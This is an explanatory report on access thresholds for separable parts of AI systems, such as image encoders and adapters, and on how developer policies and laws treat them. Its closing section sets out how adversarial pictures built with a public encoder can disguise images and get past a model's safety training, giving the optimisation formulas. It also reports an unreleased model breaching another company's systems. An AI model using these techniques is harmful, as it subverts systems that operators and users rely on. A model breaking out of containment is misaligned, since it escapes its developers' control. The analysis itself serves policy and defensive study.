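# Component-level access thresholds in frontier AI release policies

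## What are the parts of an AI system, and what does it mean to have access to one?

An access threshold is a stated level of access to an AI system at which a policy requires a safeguard, a review or a refusal to release. Many thresholds depend on who can obtain a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A component-level threshold would depend on who can obtain or alter one separable part of the system. For example, a developer might keep its language model secret and sell answers over the internet. To let the model handle pictures, the developer adds an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers). If anyone can download that encoder, an outsider can have all of its weights but none of the language model's. This leaves open whether the outsider has access to the system.

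*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) described attacks that used a public encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, without access to the language model. Whether such an attacker has "access" to the system depends on what the system's parts are and what a person can do with each.

### Model and system

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London think tank RUSI, defines a model as the trained neural network, with its architecture and weights. A system is an application that combines the model with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. One model can be used in many systems, and the model and the system need not be equally open. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of a company customising an open base model into a closed consumer product.

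On this division, a safety filter belongs to the system, not the model. People with a stake in the answer disagree about whether an image encoder is part of the model, though it looks like part of it because it is a trained network and the model cannot process pictures without it. In late December 2025, NAVER Cloud (2025), part of the South Korean internet company Naver, openly released a reasoning model called HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. Critics soon claimed that its encoder weights closely matched those of a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Naver representative replied, in The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, that the encoder was "a kind of tool that is compatible with the foundation model" and that Naver could switch to its own. The South Korean government, which was judging whether Naver had built its model independently,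 counted the encoder as part of what Naver had to build.

It is also unclear whether Naver changed the encoder's weights. According to The Asia Business Daily, the government found that Naver had used Alibaba's encoder weights without modification. Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), states that the encoder stayed "unfrozen" throughout training, so its weights kept changing. If both statements concern the same model, they can't both be right. The answer determines whether an outsider who downloads Alibaba's encoder gets an exact copy of the one Naver uses or only a related version.

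### From picture to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a parking sign and asks whether parking is free on Sundays. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which documents a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, gives dimensions that make it easy to trace the path from the photograph to the answer.

The photograph enters as 384 by 384 pixels with three colour values each. The encoder, a public one from Google called SigLIP, divides it into a grid of 27 by 27 patches and returns one vector for each patch, so 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers. These vectors are the picture's embedding. The language model cannot use them yet, because it works with vectors of 2,048 numbers. A small network called the projector therefore maps each of the 729 vectors to one of the right length. (Alibaba's developers call this part a merger and Naver's call it a linear adapter, but it does the same job.)

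Meanwhile, the software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 2,048 numbers for each. The picture's vectors replace an image placeholder in this sequence, and the language model then processes both kinds of vector the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, where the picture's vectors join the text's in the model's context.

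The language model processes the sequence and passes a vector to the output layer, which turns it into one unnormalised score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. The process repeats with that token added to the sequence until the answer is complete. The operator may also run a safety classifier, a separate model outside this loop that scores the user's input before it reaches the language model, or the answer before it reaches the user. The operator's software uses the score to pass the message on or block it. A classifier that examines only text cannot detect a problem in a photograph.

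Leaving the classifier aside, the whole path is a composition of functions:

answer = f(projector(encoder(image)), text)

Here f stands for the language model together with its output layer and sampling rule. *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026), a paper on a navigation system, writes the inner part the same way, as a projector applied to the output of an image encoder.

In the formula, the picture reaches f only through the encoder. If two pictures produce the same embedding, f receives the same input and assigns the same probabilities to every possible answer, whatever f is. So a person who has only the encoder can establish that two pictures are equivalent for a language model they have never seen, and encoder attacks rely on this property. The person still can't establish what the model will answer to either picture. A near match also guarantees less than an exact one, because f may magnify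 a small difference.

The anatomy above is common but not universal. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which the encoder also feeds vectors from three of its intermediate levels into the first three layers of the language model. All the image information still comes from the encoder, but two pictures would have to match at those levels as well as at the final output to give the language model the same input. Other models, such as those discussed in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026), have no separate encoder to download.

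When a model has an encoder, it is usually small compared with the rest of the model. *GroundingPI* (2026) joins the encoder of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to a Qwen language model. The encoder has 401,214,464 of the combined model's roughly 4.844 billion parameters (8.3%), and the projector has 27,267,584 (0.6%). The encoder in the largest Qwen3-VL model has about 400 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's 235 billion.

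Deployed encoders also differ from public ones to varying degrees. VectraYX-Vision-1B keeps SigLIP's weights fixed by default. The Qwen3-VL team started from the public weights of SigLIP's successor, SigLIP-2, and then trained the encoder jointly with the projector and the language model on about two trillion tokens.

### Adapters

A developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining all of its weights, or by leaving them alone and adding a small set of new ones. The added set is called an adapter, and the original model is called the base model. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced.

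Take one weight matrix W₀ in the base model, of size d by k. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any of its entries, so the update is another matrix with d × k numbers. LoRA restricts the update to a product BA, in which B has size d by r, A has size r by k, and r (the rank) is much smaller than d or k. For an input x the layer then computes, up to a constant scaling of the second term:

h = W₀x + BAx

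Training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B. The adapter adds dr weights for B and rk for A, or r(d + k) in total. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same count. With d = k = 8,192 and r = 16, the adapter has 262,144 weights, which is 0.39% of the 67,108,864 in the full matrix. For a square matrix the fraction is 2r/d, so at a fixed rank the adapter gets relatively smaller as the base model gets wider.

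Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each new task on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, with rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix. The smaller file works only with the 350-gigabyte base model, but one base can serve a hundred adapters, for about 354 gigabytes in all. People now share adapter files freely, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules on public platforms.

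A developer can merge an adapter into the base model by adding BA to W₀ and distributing the sum, which runs exactly as fast as the original. Anyone who has both the merged weights and W₀ can recover BA by subtraction. Whether an adapter counts as a component therefore depends partly on how the developer packages the model, which is awkward for any rule that names adapters.

### Kinds of access

Read access to a component means being able to inspect its weights, and write access means being able to change them. Hurel and colleagues list the two separately in their table of what outside evaluators may need. The distinction is useful because someone can have one without the other. A company that sells fine-tuning over the internet gives customers a limited form of write access without read access, since they can change a model's behaviour with their own data while the weights stay on the company's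 servers. Our outsider with the public encoder can read every weight and alter their own copy, but has no write access to the copy on the developer's servers.

A second vocabulary comes from software testing, and Stephen Casper and colleagues applied it to AI audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access lets a person send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as input embeddings, the activity of inner neurons or the probabilities from which the system samples. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in a value such as a weight would change the output), and the ability to fine-tune the system. Casper and colleagues also coined "de facto white-box" access, which lets a person run any process on the system indirectly but not copy its weights.

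Writers draw these lines in different places. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, whereas Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve white-box for people who can also choose the mathematical training objective. The disagreement about encoders is more serious. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the vision encoder in what white-box access provides, while *Jailbreak in pieces* calls an attack that uses only the vision encoder "black-box". Both labels are defensible, because the first refers to what the attacker can see of the encoder and the second to what the attacker can see of the language model.

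Which part someone can access and what kind of access they have are separate questions. Charnock and colleagues in effect ask both about the safety classifier. They treat being able to switch it on or off as black-box access, seeing its responses as grey-box, and inspecting it directly as white-box. Assuming the developer left the public encoder unchanged, the answers for the outsider in the opening case are as follows:

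| Part | Read access | Write access to the copy in service | What else the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Yes, by download | No | Every intermediate value, on their own machine |
| Projector | No | No | Nothing directly |
| Language model | No | Only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | The text of the answer |
| Output layer | No | Only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | Token probabilities, if the developer returns them |
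| Safety classifier | No | No | Refusals |

No single word from the black, grey and white series describes this table.

### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels, whereas arguments about release often use only "open" and "closed". The first level is fully closed, and people outside the developer may not know that such a system exists. The second is gradual or staged release, as when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The third is hosted access, which lets people use a model through a website or chat interface, and the fourth is API access, which lets their software query it and sometimes fine-tune it. The fifth level is downloadable systems, and the sixth is fully open systems, which include the training data and the other components.

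A system's place on this gradient can change against the developer's wishes. Solaiman reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release. Restricting access again is much harder because, as NTIA points out, a developer cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them. Solaiman also cautions that systems that allow only queries can still be attacked.

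The gradient mostly ranks whole systems, and Solaiman grants that it does not fully capture the many components in a release. In the opening case, the encoder is downloadable but the language model is available only through an API, so any single position for the system would misdescribe one of them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines components one at a time. It also separates release from access, because a released component is useful only to people with the hardware, skill and money to run it. For example, Meta's downloadable language model Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory at its original precision, and the processors alone cost $300,000 or more.

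This limit largely does not apply to small components. At the same precision of two bytes per parameter, the encoder in *GroundingPI* takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Almost anyone could therefore afford to run a released encoder, even though cost may keep most people from running a released frontier model.

### Two harms

The word "misuse" covers two different harms. In one, a person gains a dangerous capability for themselves. Someone who copies a language model's weights and trains away its refusals can use it on their own machines for as long as they like, and the developer can neither watch nor stop them. In the other, a person subverts a system that someone else runs. For example, a picture on a web page might cause a company's assistant to send a customer's files to a stranger. The attacker doesn't obtain the model, but the company and its customers are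 harmed until the company repairs the system or switches it off.

Hurel and colleagues name seven categories of security risk, and several fit this distinction. Model theft and capability reconstruction belong with the first harm, and model manipulation belongs mostly with the second. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training, can belong with either. A user who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot to get dangerous instructions has subverted someone else's system to gain a capability, though the operator can still close the user's account.

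The parts of a system contribute differently to the two harms. Someone with a full set of language-model weights can use the model's capabilities, and can also rehearse attacks on a private copy of somebody else's system. An adapter can provide the capabilities if its holder also has the base model. An image encoder produces vectors, not text, so it offers almost nothing to someone who wants instructions for a weapon. But every picture the company's assistant receives passes through the encoder, so an attacker could use a copy of it to rehearse attacks on the assistant.

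## What do present policies and laws treat as the thing to be guarded?

Companies and legislatures that have written rules for powerful AI models mostly want to prevent theft of the weights. They also want to stop people from getting dangerous help through a model's ordinary interface. Their rules hardly mention encoders and adapters, although some definitions are broad enough to cover them.

### What counts as a weight

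Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It defines weights as all of a model's learnable parameters, meaning the numbers that training can change. This excludes choices that engineers make by hand, such as the number of layers.

An image encoder's parameters are learnable, so if the encoder is part of the model, they are among the model's weights. A frozen encoder, such as the SigLIP encoder in VectraYX-Vision-1B, is a harder case. Google trained its parameters earlier, and anyone with a copy could train them further, but they stay fixed while VectraYX-Vision-1B is trained. The more natural reading is probably that they still count as the model's weights, because the definition covers any parameter that training can change, even if this model's training left it fixed.

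Adapters also consist of learnable parameters, but these belong to the base model only if the developer has merged them into it. A safety classifier's learnable parameters are the weights of a different model.

The definition doesn't specify how many of a model's weights someone must hold to have "the weights". A thief who copied only the encoder in *GroundingPI* would have 401 million weights but couldn't use them to generate text. Nevo and colleagues concentrate on weights because they are the product of costly data, computing and research, so a thief who has them can run the model without paying for any of that. That reason applies much better to a complete set than to a fragment. But a fragment that can't run the model may still be useful for attacking it, and the definition doesn't help a developer decide how closely to guard such a fragment.

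Nevo and colleagues define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by how strong an attacker each should withstand. SL3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions. Developers now cite these levels in their policies.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "model weight", in the singular, as a numerical parameter in an AI model that helps determine its outputs. Every parameter of a working encoder meets this description, so the definition covers more than most people have in mind when they talk about stealing "the weights". Like RAND's definition, however, it does not specify how many weights matter.

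### Anthropic

The triggers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary policy of the company that makes the Claude models, are mostly capabilities. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has four thresholds:

- AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- They can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.
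- They have enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.
- They can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, with AI research as the present focus.

For every threshold except sabotage, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that its model does not make catastrophic harm much more likely, either through its "product surfaces" or through stolen weights. A product surface is anything customers use to reach the model, such as a chat window or an API.

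Anthropic recommends stronger protection at higher thresholds. To address the misuse of AI for known weapons, it asks for precautions against "opportunistic" theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. For novel weapons and automated research, it thinks a developer would probably need security roughly at RAND's SL4.

The wording also becomes broader at these higher thresholds. Anthropic writes of harm through unauthorised access to models or unauthorised modification of them, "including via stolen or modified model weights". The word "including" means that the guarded object here is the model, and that its weights are only one way to gain access to it. The wording also covers write access, so it would apply to an intruder who altered the weights on Anthropic's servers without copying anything. But Anthropic doesn't define weights in the policy or mention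 partial copies, adapters or encoders.

All of this wording comes from a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The division between industry recommendations and the company's own plans dates from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February 2026 rewrite, which used the same language about weights. The company's own plan for known weapons is to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) the ASL Standards were sets of technical and operational measures. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers that guard the model, security controls, and access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers.

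Under these exemptions, two customers can query the same weights, without either holding a copy, and get different answers because only one of them goes through the classifier, which sits outside the model. When Anthropic first described its plans for such exemptions in October 2024, it proposed to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore has a rule about access to a system without one of its components, although it presents the rule as a way of adjusting safeguards to the user.

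The same 2024 plan, which was non-binding, is unusually specific about how to guard weights. Employees would get temporary access, and only with a justification and a colleague's approval. Researchers would work with tools that give no direct access to the weights. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. The plan extends some protections beyond weights, proposing compartments based on asset type, restrictions on who can see training techniques, and monitoring of access to "model weights and high value IP".

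In its plan, Anthropic lists classifiers among the deployment safeguards that protect the model, but says nothing specific about protecting the classifiers' own weights. Classifiers, encoders and unreleased adapters could count as valuable intellectual property and would fit naturally in separate compartments for each type of asset, but Anthropic doesn't place them there in the plan.

Anthropic has also had reason to doubt that theft is always the main danger. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained in the policy's changelog that the weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people with access to unguarded models. A universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, seemed more likely than theft to give them that access. The argument covers one threat at one level of capability, but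 it implies that the harm can occur without theft, because a jailbreak can give many people the use of an unguarded model while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first, can reproduce some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. In October 2024 Anthropic removed a commitment to protect against distillation from its ASL-2 security standard. Anthropic said that models at that level had not yet reached potentially harmful capabilities, but that distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

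### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) is more explicit about weights than Anthropic's policy. Meta assigns each frontier model one of three risk thresholds before applying any safeguards. A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, or the loss of human control over AI. It is Critical if just developing it further could do so, or if deploying it could uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. All other models are "moderate or lower".

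At the High threshold, Meta promises "heightened access controls to model weights" and security protections against tampering and exfiltration (unauthorised copying out of the company). At the Critical threshold it promises much the same, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, this qualification appears only at the higher threshold. This may be partly because, as Meta says elsewhere in the document, active development needs a broad team to work with the model, which is incompatible with restricting the weights to very few people. Meta says it will continue developing such a model only once it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

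Tampering requires write access, and exfiltration requires read access followed by copying, so Meta's policy covers both kinds of access. Like Anthropic's, it doesn't define weights, and it doesn't mention partial copies, adapters or encoders. However, three of its rules come close to addressing components.

Meta presumes that after "non-material" fine-tuning that increases dangerous capabilities, a model keeps the risk threshold of the underlying model and needs at least equivalent safeguards. An adapter is one way of fine-tuning, so a High model with a small adapter attached would presumably still be High. The rule classifies the modified model but doesn't cover the adapter file on its own, which may be a few megabytes and could be shared separately.

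Meta publishes a "preparedness report" on the risks of each frontier release, and it may need a new report when it changes a released model in a way that materially increases dangerous capabilities. Its examples of such changes include new input modalities, such as vision and audio, so adding an image encoder to a text model could lead to a review. The review would cover the model's new capabilities, but Meta has no corresponding rule for when outsiders can already download the encoder.

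Meta's instructions for testing safeguards come closest to setting an access threshold. For a closed deployment, testers must consider adversaries who have API access and use the best available jailbreaks. For a release of weights or a deployment with a fine-tuning API, they must also consider adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Meta thus groups customers who can fine-tune a hosted model with people who have downloaded the weights, based on what they can do to the model rather than whether they possess its weights.

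Nothing comparable exists for someone who can read only one part of a model. Meta distinguishes a "closed release", in which the model runs in Meta's products but outsiders don't get open weights, from an "open release" of the weights. A secret language model with a published encoder would not fit neatly into either category. However, Meta says its descriptions of adversaries are examples, not a fixed list of attack techniques, so its testers could include an adversary who has the encoder if they thought that realistic.

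A separate obstacle is the definition of "Frontier AI", to which the whole framework applies. A general-purpose generative model qualifies if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the dangerous areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models elsewhere, or to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. It also qualifies if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those for fine-tuning. An image encoder generates nothing, and its training compute would normally be far too small. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at:

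C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The encoder in the largest Qwen3-VL model has about 400 million parameters. If all two trillion tokens of the model's joint training had gone through the encoder, the total would be 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, about 20,000 times below Meta's threshold. This overestimates the encoder's share of joint training, because many of the tokens were text. Google's earlier training of SigLIP-2 adds to the total, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap. An encoder can therefore fall under the framework as part of a larger model, but hardly ever on its own.

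In its framework, Meta treats classifiers as protection. It mentions LlamaFirewall, which uses classifiers to screen inputs for prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). It also gives sample standards for how a protected system should behave. One requires the system to refuse or respond safely to at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40% under every attack in a typical portfolio. Testers measure this on the finished system, so the results depend heavily on which attacks they include in the portfolio.

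### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy is in transition. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary on that version, a High rating in any of the three triggers security controls. In biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity, it also triggers safeguards against misuse before OpenAI offers the model to the public. A High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls, which suggests that OpenAI worried less there about what customers might ask the model than about who could obtain it.

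OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the next rating, Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

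Rules about stolen weights aim to keep outsiders from reaching a model, but the Hugging Face breach also led OpenAI to expect trouble from the model itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training so that a model under development can't reach outsiders. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise begins with containing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, then covers monitoring inside the company and protection against misuse outside it. Both documents guard the boundary around a running system, so the tools and network connections it can use matter as much as where its weights are stored.

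Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigations. These levels trigger deployment mitigations against misuse and, separately, security mitigations against exfiltration of the model's weights. The framework takes its recommended security levels from RAND's scale.

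DeepMind also gives a reason for guarding weights that isn't part of RAND's cost argument: someone who has the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. A thief can train away the model's refusals and run the copied weights without any classifier the developer deployed with them. By this reasoning, a component's importance depends partly on whether safeguards still work once someone has it. The argument is strongest for a full language model. An encoder can't answer forbidden questions, so releasing it doesn't directly remove any refusals.

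### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for the most powerful ones, to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, mentions weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things providers could secure, a broader list than most developers give.

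The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Under Commitment 6, signatories agree to protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. They must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including non-state outsiders and insiders. The detailed measures concern "unreleased model parameters", and include keeping a register of the devices and locations that store them and encrypting them in storage and in transit.

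Commitment 6 exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The duty for a covered model ends when its parameters become publicly available for download or when the signatory securely deletes them.

The exemption is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model if a stronger one is already free to download. But the Code compares whole models by capability, and the same comparison would be hard to make for a component. An encoder may recognise pictures no better than a dozen public ones and still be the only one that produces the exact vectors a particular language model expects. It would look easy to replace in a capability test, although its value to an attacker might lie in that exact match.

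It is unclear what "its parameters" means for the end of the duty when some parameters are public and others are not. If a developer publishes the encoder but keeps the language model secret, the only reasonable reading is that the duty continues for the language model. On that reading, the Code already applies part by part to some extent, but only based on what the developer has published. It doesn't instruct developers to consider, before publishing one part, what that part reveals about the others.

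Adapters also raise the issue of when, under EU law, a person who modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the Commission's threshold for that type of model, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk.

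The rule of thumb above shows how high this line is. The original training takes about 6ND operations, and fine-tuning the same model on D′ tokens takes about 6ND′. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves:

modification ÷ original ≈ D′ ÷ D

To pass one third of the original compute, a modifier has to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or five trillion if the base model was trained on 15 trillion. An adapter trained on ten million tokens would use less than a millionth of the original compute. The share would be even lower in practice, because training only an adapter needs fewer operations per token than the rule of thumb assumes. Almost everyone who makes an adapter therefore stays outside the provider rules. The Commission chose to measure compute, which is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to how much a modification changes what the model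 will do.

### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, is more exact about weights than the developers' policies are. It defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

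The Act places its main duty on large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These include unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.

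Read literally, the definition covers an encoder that is part of a frontier model, because training has adjusted the encoder's numbers and they help turn a picture into an answer. The duty to secure weights has no minimum quantity, so a developer couldn't object that a thief took only 1% of them. But the duty applies only to "unreleased" weights, so it matters where the encoder came from. The conflicting accounts of Naver's model illustrate this, although that dispute has nothing to do with California. The duty doesn't cover Alibaba's encoder weights if a developer uses them unchanged, because they are already public, but if the developer keeps training the encoder, the new values are unreleased weights, even when they remain very close to the public ones.

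Whether an adapter to a frontier model would qualify is less certain. It alters how the model turns inputs into outputs, but its parameters may not count as "in" the frontier model if they are stored in a separate file. The safety classifier is normally a separate model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so its weights would not qualify. The Act leaves much of this to developers, because it requires them to describe their security practices but doesn't prescribe a standard.

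OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Act and the EU Code, while the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its own approach. Anthropic similarly uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense in its policy and leaves statutory definitions, such as California's, to separate compliance documents. A developer can therefore use a legal definition of weights in one document but not in another.

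New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. In that version, reportable safety incidents included the theft, accidental release or "escape" of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, if this increased the risk of critical harm. They also included critical failures of technical or administrative controls, such as controls on who can modify the model. A control failure could be reportable without any loss of weights, so a disabled safety classifier might have qualified. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

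The federal government has tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have restricted exports of advanced chips and required licences to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not apply to weights that their developers had published. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

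An export rule needs to cover something that either crosses a border or doesn't, and a file of weights fits this better than a capability does. But this makes the rule awkward to apply to incomplete copies. An exporter who sent half of a model's layers abroad, or an adapter without its base model, would have sent parameters that help determine the model's outputs, but the recipient still could not run the model.

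In July 2024, in response to the 2023 executive order's request for advice on powerful models with widely available weights, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them at that time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. It also wanted officials to consider marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

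The order's category of "dual-use foundation models" covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so an encoder with 400 million would be far too small to qualify. NTIA's advice therefore concerned the release of whole large models and should not be read as a finding that small components are safe to publish. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the idea of marginal risk carries over well to components. For an encoder, it would mean comparing what an attacker can do with that encoder and with the best public substitute.

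### The texts side by side

| Text | Guarded object, with its definition if there is one | Trigger | Treatment of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Models and their weights, against misuse, theft and modification; no definition of weights | Mostly capability thresholds | Classifiers as protection; no mention of partial copies, adapters or encoders |
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | Model weights, against tampering and exfiltration; no definition | High or Critical risk before safeguards | Fine-tuned models inherit the risk threshold; new input types can require a report; classifiers as protection; no mention of partial copies, adapters or encoders |
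| OpenAI, version 2 (2025), under revision | The model, through security controls and safeguards against misuse | High or Critical capability | Safeguards against misuse as protection |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Model weights, against exfiltration; deployed models, against misuse | Critical capability levels | Safeguards deployed with the model as protection |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 6 (2025) | The model and its infrastructure, especially unreleased parameters | Systemic risk, unless a more capable model is downloadable | The duty ends when the parameters are public; no separate rule for a part |
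| EU guidelines on modifiers (2025) | Not a security rule: they settle who counts as a provider | More than a third of the original compute | Adapters count only through the compute spent on them |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Unreleased model weights: parameters that training adjusts and that help turn inputs into outputs | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duty | Definition broad enough for a built-in encoder; no mention of adapters or classifiers |
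| US export rule (January 2025, abandoned in May 2025) | Unpublished model weights | More than 10²⁶ operations | Parameters as such, with published weights left out |

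## What can an attacker do with the image encoder alone?

An attacker with a copy of a system's image encoder can alter a harmless-looking picture so that the language model receives almost the same vectors as it would for a completely different picture. In tests on open models, researchers have used such pictures to get forbidden answers and to make models describe the pictures wrongly. They made the pictures without using the language model's weights.

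### Matching one picture to another

A language model can't tell apart two pictures with the same embedding. If an attacker adjusts a photograph of a bicycle until its embedding equals that of a kitchen photograph, the model will answer questions about the adjusted picture as if it showed a kitchen, though a person would still see a bicycle.

Finding the right adjustment is an optimisation problem. Let x be the original picture, δ the change to its pixels, E the encoder and t the target embedding (here, the kitchen's). The attacker looks for the δ that achieves the following:

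minimise ‖E(x + δ) − t‖², with no colour value changing by more than ε

Anyone who can read the encoder's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the embedding. The attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to bring the embedding closer to the target t. The limit ε on the total change to each colour value keeps the changes hard to notice. Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 allows a change of at most four levels.

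Other attacks work through the whole model. The attacker picks an output y in advance and looks for the change that makes it most probable:

minimise −log p(y | x + δ, question)

This calculation needs the weights of every part between the picture and the answer, not only the encoder's, but it gives the attacker precise control over the output. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran such an attack on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins OpenAI's CLIP encoder to a language model. They tried six target strings, including a false warning about financial markets and a command to send an email, on 25 pictures each. LLaVA's output contained the exact string in all 150 attempts, although no colour value in the pictures changed by more than two levels.

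Embedding matching doesn't give the attacker this control over the wording. Even with a perfect match, the attacker gets only the answer that the target picture would have got, and the language model's safety training is still intact. The attacker mainly gains a way to disguise a picture that a person or an image filter would have stopped. The optimisation uses neither the question nor the language model, so the same altered picture can work with many questions and on any system with the same encoder.

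### Forbidden answers

*Jailbreak in pieces* (Erfan Shayegani, Yue Dong and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh, University of California, Riverside) gave the first clear demonstration that this method can get past a language model's safety training. The attack split a forbidden request between a picture, which contained the dangerous subject, and a text prompt, which made a vague request about whatever the picture showed. Safety training had taught the language models to refuse forbidden text, but nothing in the text prompt was forbidden.

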